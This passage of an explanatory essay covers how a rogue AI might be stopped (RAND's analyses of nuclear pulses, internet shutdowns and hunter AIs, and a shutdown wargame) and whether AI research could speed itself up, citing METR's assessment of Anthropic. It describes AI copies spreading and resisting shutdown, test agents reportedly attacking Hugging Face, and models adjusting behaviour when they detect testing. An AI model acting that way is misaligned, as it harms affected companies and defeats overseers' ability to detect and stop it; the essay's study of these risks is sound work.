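If the copies double daily, *r* is 1 and responders must remove more than half of them every day to reduce their number. Starting from 1,000 copies, removing 60 per cent a day would leave about one copy after 31 days, while removing 40 per cent a day would leave about 285,000. Slowing the copying makes the search much easier. If network restrictions reduced *r* to 0.1, responders would only need to remove more than about 9 per cent a day.

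In practice the copies would run out of suitable machines. The largest models need servers with several expensive AI chips, which most computers lack, so responders could concentrate on data centres and well-equipped laboratories. Smaller models run on ordinary computers but can do less. Copies that aren't running are the hardest to find, because a file on a disk uses no computing power and sends no messages.

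### Nuclear explosions in space

If an AI had spread this widely and threatened a catastrophe, governments might consider more drastic measures. Vermeer (2025) examined three of them for the US research organisation RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He chose measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice.

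The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which a nuclear warhead produces when it explodes in space. The pulse includes a brief, intense electric field that induces high voltages in wires on the ground. At the field's usual maximum of 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre antenna picks up 500 volts, which could permanently damage small components connected to it.

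Buildings weaken the field. Metal walls without windows reduce it about tenfold, so the same antenna indoors would pick up only 50 volts. Vermeer suspects that large computing centres, the most likely targets, are especially well shielded in this way. Longer wires pick up more energy, so the pulse could harm the power grid more than the servers. Damaging the grid might still cut off the AI's electricity, but it would cut off everyone else's too. Nobody can confidently predict the overall damage without setting off a real pulse.

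Some effects of a single explosion reach over a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds three-quarters of its maximum over only about 100,000, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out in time, because each one disturbs the part of the atmosphere that produces the pulse.

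Other nuclear powers would probably see these explosions as a surprise attack and might respond in kind. The pulse would also have to harm the AI more than the people fighting it, who also need electricity, telephones and computers. If the AI had backups or shielded robots, the attack could leave people worse off. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable. If responders know which data centres the AI is using, they can cut the power there with far less damage.

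### Turning off the internet

The purpose of an internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from making more copies of itself and coordinating the existing ones. The internet has no single off switch, so Vermeer considers three partial methods.

One method relies on the border gateway protocol, which separately owned networks use to exchange lists of the addresses they can reach. If all the big backbone companies withdrew their lists at once, most of the internet would become unreachable even though every cable still worked. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and monitoring software might automatically reverse the abrupt change. A capable AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks.

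Another method targets the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Washington would have a better chance of getting them all to act. Other servers keep copies of recent answers, so it would probably take a day for most lookups to fail. But the names exist mainly for people's convenience. An AI could store the numerical addresses and carry on, while most people would be unable to reach their bank's website.

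The last method is to disconnect the equipment itself. Over 1,500 exchange points connect networks, and undersea cables carry more than 99 per cent of traffic between continents. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. The rest could still travel over satellites and the private links that large technology companies own. Vermeer thinks disconnecting everything in time to matter would be physically impossible.

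Even a partial shutdown would disrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control and the industrial systems that run water and power. It would also only contain the AI, and people would still have to organise the removal of every copy without the internet. The calculation about spreading copies suggests that slowing the AI down could still be worthwhile, but only if responders had another way to find and delete the copies.

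### Software sent after software

Vermeer's remaining option is to use specialised AI against the rogue one. He describes two kinds, neither of which exists yet.

"Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would have to change themselves quickly enough to survive its countermeasures. Ideally they would have a kill switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find it and use it first, so Vermeer treats it as optional. Self-copying programs have spread out of control before. The student who wrote the Morris worm in 1988 included a check for machines that already had a copy, but he set the worm to ignore the answer one time in seven, and the worm overloaded thousands of computers.

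A "hunter/killer" AI would instead look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would have to break into computers, outwit an opponent that adapts, and remain under human control. Vermeer worries that the last two requirements may be incompatible, because an AI with tight restrictions might lose to one with none. The same tradeoff makes a broad controller harder to switch off than a narrow one. But the hunter's owners could give it whole data centres, an advantage over the rogue AI, which would have to steal computing power from scattered machines and defend it.

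He considers these tools highly speculative, but more likely to work than the other two options. He also suggests trying the AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and the nuclear pulse only if all else fails. The order matters because the hunting software spreads over the internet, so an early shutdown would slow it as well as the rogue AI.

Vermeer's paper makes a good case that no government can reliably cut off a running system worldwide. It covers less of what many governments could do together, because he deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and anything that required lengthy negotiations. He thinks plans agreed before a crisis could allow rapid local and national responses that do much less damage than one country acting globally on its own.

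### Working out what to shut down

RAND also tested how officials might make such decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", held over two months starting in spring 2025. Participants played the president's senior national security advisers. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation.

Fifty people took part across the four runs. Seventeen were current or former US officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Everyone in the last run was a current or former official, while nine of the twelve people in the third were junior analysts.

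In the first half, participants learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving cars, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks were coming in from around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later. By then, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents outside anyone's control, which were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The agents didn't communicate, and their motives were unknown.

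Not knowing the source held participants up because each suspect called for a different response.

| Suspected source | Response that participants favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
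| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking it to help disconnect networks. Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres the attackers might have compromised and strengthening the defences of essential infrastructure.

Participants wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but even if they had known the source, they wouldn't have known which machines those were or whether the government could shut them down. They asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug but didn't have one, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. The government would also have depended on the owners of affected networks for information about the AI's behaviour.

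Smith and colleagues report that many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second half. That is little evidence of how likely such a disaster is, because the researchers had written a story in which the agents were already almost everywhere. The difficulty of attribution is more informative, because it came up in all four runs, with very different groups of people, and required nothing futuristic, only an attack with no obvious source.

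In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Because the agents were part of its own tests, OpenAI could act against them without first persuading another company or government. It could have acted sooner if it had known that they were the source.

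### Why "just shut it down" is hard

Christiano's second Hinton lecture covers why "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds, according to Christiano and Wiblin's introduction. His reasons mostly concern the people who would have to cooperate.

An AI could spread the public confusion that Christiano describes while a government was trying to shut it down, as Gibbs reports. Engineers who suspected officials of using the danger as an excuse to seize power might refuse to disconnect machines, and judges might block the order. They could be right to do so, since a government might really be abusing its power. Participants in RAND's exercise were confused even though no one in the story was trying to mislead them, which suggests that an AI wouldn't have to be very persuasive to cause this kind of trouble.

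Stopping is also risky for whoever does it first. BetaKit reports that Christiano mentioned the risks of not using AI while other people, companies and countries do. An army that switched off its AI during a confrontation would be at a disadvantage against one that didn't. Each side might therefore refuse to stop first, even if it agreed that everyone should stop.

The developer may have similar reasons to hesitate. According to Mowshowitz, if an advanced model took over the company's computers, the company might not be able to afford to undo the takeover, or might not survive the attempt. Its managers would then be tempted to leave the model running and hope to regain control gradually.

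People may also get too little warning. Christiano said in a later lecture that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the tester wants. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence that a system is safe to connect to something important. He also told Patel that if a developer held back a very powerful model for safety reasons, he would expect a good chance of it leaking or being stolen. The developer could then switch off its own copies while the thief's continued to run.

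Some of these points depend on AI far more capable than today's, particularly the idea that a system could manipulate a whole country during an emergency. But people would be reluctant to be the first to shut off even a narrow trading program or a military planning tool, and they might leave it on even if it didn't resist.

### What AI still needs from people

The main reason to expect people to win such a contest is that AI needs things only people currently provide. People make the chips in a small number of very complicated factories, run the power stations and replace broken parts. Control over these supplies would give people a considerable advantage.

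Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator, makes an economic version of this argument. In a debate that Shapira introduces in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Narayanan claims that a market where somebody has to pay for every data centre will keep any one AI from taking control of the future. He compares the usual story of AI doom to a perpetual motion machine and puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero".

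The need for money is a constraint. Whoever pays the bill will eventually notice a program that earns nothing and uses a thousand expensive chips. But an AI that makes its owner rich could get all the electricity it needs from people who want it to continue. A criminal AI could steal money or computing power, and companies don't always notice what is running on their machines. The need for money therefore makes a takeover harder, but it doesn't justify putting the probability at zero. Shapira holds roughly the same view.

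These dependencies also differ in how quickly their loss would stop a system. Cutting the power stops a server at once. If technicians walked out, the same server might run for months before something important broke, and a ban on new chips might have no noticeable effect for years. Cutting the power is the only one of the three measures that would help in an emergency, and only if people know where the servers are and control the supply.

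Vermeer's bleak assessment rests partly on the assumption that the rogue AI can keep running without human maintainers. If it can't, responders could isolate the data centres they knew about, stop supplying spare parts and wait for the remaining machines to fail, without using nuclear explosions. Waiting would be much less effective if robots could run power stations and repair servers. Evidence that such robots were close would therefore be a better warning sign than another high score on a reasoning test.

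People and an AI can also depend on each other. People provide the AI's electricity, but the AI might run the grid that delivers it. The grid company could still cut off the AI if the company could keep the power on for everyone else.

### Laws that require an off switch

A law can require developers to prepare for a shutdown, give officials the authority to order one, or do both. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required preparation. Before training one of the largest and most expensive models, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and any modified versions under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting in part that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings.

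The bill would have covered only a single company's listed copies. It didn't require developers to switch off copies that other people had obtained, which would have been impossible, so it would have done nothing about stolen ones. It also required developers to take into account the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, which was sensible but could have given them a reason to delay in the cases that mattered most.

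The European Union's AI Act instead regulates systems according to what they are used for. Its rules for high-risk AI cover safety components in the supply of electricity and water, among other uses. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". This requirement is important for a grid controller because stopping halfway through a sequence of switching operations could cause the blackout that the operators were trying to avoid.

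Neither approach would have given RAND's participants everything they wanted. They needed to reach the makers of robots, vehicles and industrial equipment at short notice, including foreign companies that US law might not bind. Some participants suggested physical switches inside the machines, because an attacker could disable a software-only switch. But a switch that lets a government disable every car or drone also gives it a powerful means of repression, and would attract hackers. Smith and colleagues report that participants raised civil rights and security concerns of this kind in two of the four runs.

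A legal power to order a shutdown is also of little use if the order is unlikely to be carried out. Officials need enough technical knowledge to decide which systems to stop, and much of that knowledge is held by the companies they would be giving orders to. Those companies would have commercial reasons to argue for a smaller or later shutdown, even if they acted in good faith.

### What dependence adds to the price

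The more an economy relies on an AI, the surer officials have to be before they switch it off. Suppose they believe that a system will cause $1 trillion of damage if it is out of control, and that stopping it would cost $10 billion either way. If money is all that matters, they should stop it once they think the chance that it is out of control is above 1 per cent. If businesses come to rely on the system so heavily that stopping it would cost $200 billion, that threshold rises to 20 per cent.

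Requiring more evidence before shutting a system down usually delays the decision, because evidence takes time to gather. If the system is spreading, or businesses are connecting it to more equipment each week, it will be harder and more expensive to stop by then. Officials could therefore wait too long even if they acted rationally at every step.

The people deciding on a shutdown may also not know how much harm it would do. Participants in RAND's exercise expected their emergency measures to have serious effects on the economy and society, but couldn't estimate those effects. An official who has to guess may fear the certain and immediate harm of a shutdown more than the uncertain harm of leaving the system on. A false alarm would make people harder to persuade the next time, because they would have lost a week's income for nothing.

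Preparation can reduce the harm a shutdown causes. A government could require companies to switch off the AI in one region or service at a time and measure what stops working. It could then pay for manual backups where the losses were greatest. This would cost money every year, but the government would learn how much harm to expect from a shutdown, and staff would get practice running the systems without the AI.

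That practice matters for the power grid, for example, because a grid that has gone completely dark can't simply be turned on again. Most power stations need electricity from outside to start. Grid companies keep a few stations that can start by themselves, and operators use these to restart the others one by one, reconnecting customers gradually to keep supply and demand in balance. If the AI normally managed this sequence, a government that had cut the power to stop the AI would need people who could restart the grid without it.

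## Whether AI progress can speed itself up

Governments and companies need years to train staff, build manual backups and rehearse a shutdown. They may not have those years if AI takes over AI research and each generation of systems arrives sooner than the last. But research usually gets harder as it advances, which could offset all the extra help from AI.

### From Good's machine to Bostrom's ratio

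In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good made the basic argument that AI progress could speed itself up. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

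The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good assumed the process would repeat, with each machine designing the next. Repetition alone doesn't produce an explosion. If the first successor were 10 per cent better than the original, the second 5 per cent better than the first, and every later gain half the one before, no machine in the series would be more than about 21 per cent better than the original.

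In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the missing part of the argument as a ratio:

$\text{rate of improvement} = \dfrac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$

Bostrom describes an AI's rate of improvement as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Once the AI supplies most of it, the effort grows as the AI gets better. If recalcitrance stays constant, ability then grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest at a fixed rate. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability, the AI gains a fixed amount each year. The ratio makes clear what people disagree about, but there are no established figures for either quantity.

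### The growth model

Economists who study innovation use a more precise version. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI research and development (R&D):

$\dfrac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$

*A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures the returns to research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the gain is smaller because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed team's percentage rate of improvement halves every time the software doubles in quality.

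Suppose AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The proportional growth rate of software is then

$\dfrac{1}{A}\dfrac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$

where *c* is a constant. Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. Researchers often combine the two into a single number, *r* = λ/β, and ask whether it is above 1.

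A small difference in λ changes the outcome completely. In both cases below, β is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes four months.

| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | 0.87 times | 1.15 times |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 1 month | 16 months |
| Time until software is about 1,000 times better | 23 months | 81 months |
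| Long-run behaviour | Diverges after about 31 months | Grows forever, but ever more slowly |

The factor 0.87 is 1/2<sup>0.2</sup>, because each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.2</sup>. The doubling times add up to 4 + 4 × 0.87 + 4 × 0.87<sup>2</sup> + ... = 4/(1 − 0.87), or about 31 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so *A* becomes infinite.

### Why 31 months is not a forecast

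No software can become infinitely good, so the model must fail before the 31 months are up. In the first case, doublings take less than a day once the software is over 30 billion times better than at the start, and all the remaining doublings fit into about a week. Chan and colleagues explain that this can't happen because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and physical hardware can only run so fast. Economists have also tested such models only on growth of a few per cent a year.

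Ord adds that, mathematically, progress can become infinite in a finite time only if the time between generations of AI shrinks towards zero. If each generation takes a fixed time to build, progress can't become infinite in a finite time, however fast the gains grow. Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can improve an existing model between training runs, and better methods can shorten the runs, but nobody has shown how large those improvements can be or how short the runs can get.

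An essay in Persuasion treats such limits as a decisive objection, because virtually all real processes settle into a steady state where no further improvement is possible. Chan and colleagues agree that *r* must eventually fall below 1. But a process can improve a great deal before it reaches its limit. With λ at 1.2, the growth rate doubles in the first 15 or 16 months, by which point the software is only 32 times better and the model has required nothing obviously impossible. That early period also matters most to people trying to prepare.

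### Estimating the returns to research

Chan and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated *r* in 2025 for three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

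With the same values, the model diverges after about 19 months, only two months after the full tenfold speed-up. The equation stops making sense at that point, which is a reason to trust the predicted acceleration more than the predicted date.

The estimates of *r* are also very rough. Their 90 per cent credible intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would slow down. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published in a subfield. That count can leave out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped, or include people who contributed little.

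A more serious problem is that computing power grew quickly over the same years. Some of the progress attributed to better ideas may have come from bigger computers. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives large gains when developers train at large scale but fairly small ones when they don't. If the supply of chips stopped growing, *r* could be lower than the historical estimates. However, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including them would raise *r*.

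It is also unclear what *A* should measure. More efficient software lets a company run more automated researchers, but a better training method produces a smarter researcher, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a smarter one can replace. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective workforce grows in proportion to the gain, but call this assumption potentially questionable.

According to the economics blog Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more research money than the last. They also estimate a model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

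That conclusion is compatible with Ho and Whitfill's. A β of 1.01 also means that ideas are getting harder to find, and quite fast, but a λ of 1.40 more than offsets this. To show that progress would slow down after automation, Garicano and Imas would need to show that λ is smaller than β, and rising costs alone can't establish that. Costs can also rise because companies are competing for the same chips and staff, even if the research gets no harder.

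### Experiments need computers

The model leaves out compute, the computing power researchers need for experiments. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million automated researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems. The leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers, but 20 million automated researchers couldn't all run large experiments on one company's chips.

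Whether this matters depends on how big the experiments have to be. Suppose a company has enough compute to run ten experiments at a time, and each has to be 1 per cent the size of its main training run to be informative. If better software makes all computing twice as efficient, an experiment of the same size needs half the compute. But the same software doubles the effective size of the main training run, so the experiments have to double in size too, and the company can still run only ten at a time. Better researchers could choose those experiments more carefully, but they would still have to wait for the results.

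If small experiments are informative enough, better software lets the company run more of them. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson rely on this possibility in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They argue that software progress could keep accelerating even if the amount of hardware stayed fixed once AI could do all the research. They point out that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient.

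Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested the question in 2025 by fitting data from leading AI companies in two ways. Research labour could largely replace compute in the simpler version, but not in the version where experiments had to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues report that an explosion from software alone appears impossible if experiments do have to grow this way, but that nobody knows whether they do. Researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, while others may only show up at full scale.

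Data could also run short. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. In mathematics and programming, developers have got round this by letting models attempt problems and checking the results automatically. AI research is fairly well suited to this method because a computer can measure whether a change improved a model. Biology is less suited because the feedback may have to come from slow and expensive laboratory work.

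### The work that remains for people

Tasks that AI can't do also limit the speed-up. If AI does a share *s* of the research work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, a project takes 1 − *s* times as long, so research runs 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. Research runs 1.35 times as fast when AI does 26 per cent of the work, 10 times as fast at 90 per cent, and 100 times as fast at 99 per cent. Automation could therefore have only a modest effect for years, until AI took over the last few tasks.

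Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, tries to measure this share. Chan and colleagues report that the proportion of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August. This measures automation unusually directly, but Anthropic acknowledges that its own models rated the work. A share of tasks also doesn't measure value, since AI might lead a quarter of the work but none of the few decisions on which the next model most depends.

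The amount of code is a weaker guide. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day as in earlier years. The company's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A July note by METR (2026) suggests some reasons. AI may use twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing. People may also use AI to write programs they would never have bothered with before, and these might be worth only 5 to 20 per cent as much as ordinary code.

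Experiments on programmers give much smaller numbers. METR found that in early 2025 experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks with AI. In a later trial that METR (2026) reported in February, some of the same developers took 18 per cent less time with AI and new recruits took 4 per cent less, but both results were compatible with no speed-up. METR thinks the true effect could be much larger, because the trial may have missed the developers and tasks that AI helps most. In a survey by METR (2026) that May, people estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times and their speed by 3 times, but such estimates have proved unreliable before.

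Even an accurate figure for researchers' productivity wouldn't show how fast AI improves, since research also depends on compute. In its July note, METR guesses that overall progress would double when researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that speeding up all the staff's work fourfold would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast. If progress grows as a power of labour, the exponent is about 0.55 by METR's guess and 0.40 by Redwood's estimate.

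### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Another approach is to measure the models themselves. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic, reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

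METR relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That result depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from every developer reduced the figure to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

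Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and an otherwise steady pace. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for its Haiku 5.5 model. Newer internal models, which the public can't test, raised this to 1.9 times.

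METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If this means 80 per cent of the added speed, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI, and that help multiplied that speed by about 1.6. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but it thought that factors unrelated to AI had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

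Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes further limits that METR acknowledged. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually low, which would make later growth look fast. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next twelve months. However, it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of possible obstacles changed several times during the work.

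Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redactions were meant to avoid showing other developers how to go faster, but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the research, though it was hard to tell by how much. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial interest in how fast it appeared to be moving. METR took no payment for the work.

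In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence. If the estimate were accurate, overall progress would be about 2.7 to 4 times as fast under Redwood's and METR's rules of thumb, well above the index's 1.9. The staff may have exaggerated, or a shortage of compute may be slowing their work more than the rules allow for.

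### A threshold near two

The exact figure matters because Anthropic had publicly stated, in its August 2026 Risk Report, that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests of research tasks were no longer capturing further improvement.

METR read a private version of the report, whose central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models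 of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A measurement with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether a company is at 1.9 or 2.1. A company that wants an early warning would do better to act when the interval first includes the level that worries it. Otherwise the warning may come only after months of argument about the measurement.

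### Faster progress without a closed loop

Even if METR's estimate is right, it doesn't show that AI progress is now self-sustaining. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as acceleration that needs no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's speed-up, but that is a weaker condition than no growth in compute. Citing work by Cunningham's team, Chan and colleagues judged that the gains from automation hadn't yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching it. To measure properly how far away that level is, economists would need to know how companies divide their spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, and much of this information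 is available only inside the companies.

Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI accelerating its own development. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method like that can raise the pace once without making the next method easier to find. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump with Claude Mythos Preview may have come from an unusually large amount of compute. If so, progress could slow again when Anthropic's compute returns to its earlier trend.

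The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that no explosion is close. Noahpinion summarises his four objections:

- OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process.
- Research has diminishing returns, so each gain in ability buys less extra speed.
- Faster progress will therefore need exponentially more compute and money.
- AI progress has shown no sign of accelerating yet.

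METR's report, published two months later, weakens the last objection, at least for one company and one kind of task. The first objection is still a good argument that full automation hasn't arrived. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. But METR found that AI had sped up Anthropic's work mostly by assisting researchers. AI can therefore speed up the work without completing whole projects, though it would have to complete them for the loop to run without people.

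Naam's points about diminishing returns and resources concern the same questions as *r* and the size of experiments. The available estimates can't rule out that he is right. But diminishing returns alone aren't enough to show that he is, since they also occur when λ is 1.2 and β is 1. They would have to outweigh the growth of the automated workforce.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects a radical speed-up because AI research resembles mathematics. In both, a computer can check many of the answers, so AI can practise thousands of times. He thinks an automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person, since it would work ten times as fast and never stop. (Working ten times as fast for 168 hours a week instead of 40 gives 42 times the work.) By Redwood's rule of thumb, 50 times the labour would make progress only about five times as fast, which would still be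 an enormous change. Patel's comparison is weakest where AI research needs large experiments, which mathematicians mostly don't need.

Chan and colleagues are closer to Patel than to Naam. They consider an explosion consistent with the evidence, expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and cite extrapolations in which it completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. They also warn that people who take less part in the research would lose the opportunity and expertise to find faults in it. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They also include Eth and Davidson, so the paper is not independent support for that pair's 2025 argument.

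### Would an AI build a stronger successor?

These models all assume that an AI able to build a more powerful successor would do so. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2018) argues that it might refuse because, like the people who built it, it may not be able to control what it builds.

Gans starts with an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. In his model, stronger agents can take everything that weaker ones own. He makes two assumptions:

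1. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals.
2. Gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power.

The paperclip AI starts with no power. If it switches on a power-seeking AI, that AI will soon be stronger and will take all the resources it can to become stronger still. The paperclip AI would be left with no resources to make paperclips, so it leaves the power-seeking AI switched off. It can safely switch on an AI that researches better ways to make paperclips, because that AI can't seize anything. The research AI has the same reason not to switch on a power-seeking one. Every AI in the model therefore has to get its resources by trade, and people are no worse off.

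Gans considers two objections to his argument. The first is that a superintelligent AI might be better than people at giving its successor the right goal. He doubts that this would be enough, because a successor that was unsure whether its job was finished would keep gathering power just in case. The second is that an AI might improve itself directly and keep its original goal, so it would have no successor to fear. Gans accepts that the danger would then return, but leaves open whether an AI could do this.

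His result also depends on the AI being certain that it would lose control. Suppose it can make 100 paperclips by trading peacefully, and that a power-seeking successor could seize enough resources for 10,000. An AI that cares only about the expected number of paperclips will switch on the successor if it is more than 1 per cent confident that it has engineered the successor to hand over the resources.

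The argument also doesn't rule out AI progress speeding itself up. Gans's AI is willing to switch on research AIs, and in the growth model research alone is enough to speed up progress. Gans's AI also has no rivals. An AI that expected a competitor to build a stronger successor first might risk building one itself, as AI companies do now. And while people still decide what to train next, developers could build a successor even if the current model objected.

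## Whether a fast takeoff could still be stopped

A fast process isn't necessarily hard to stop. A nuclear reactor can shut down within seconds because its control rods drop in automatically, while a country that gradually loses its trained grid operators may need many years to replace them. A fast takeoff would be unstoppable only if at least one of these conditions also held:

- Nobody notices it in time.
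- The people who could stop it don't want to.
- One developer stops, but its rivals continue.
- The AI can already resist being stopped.

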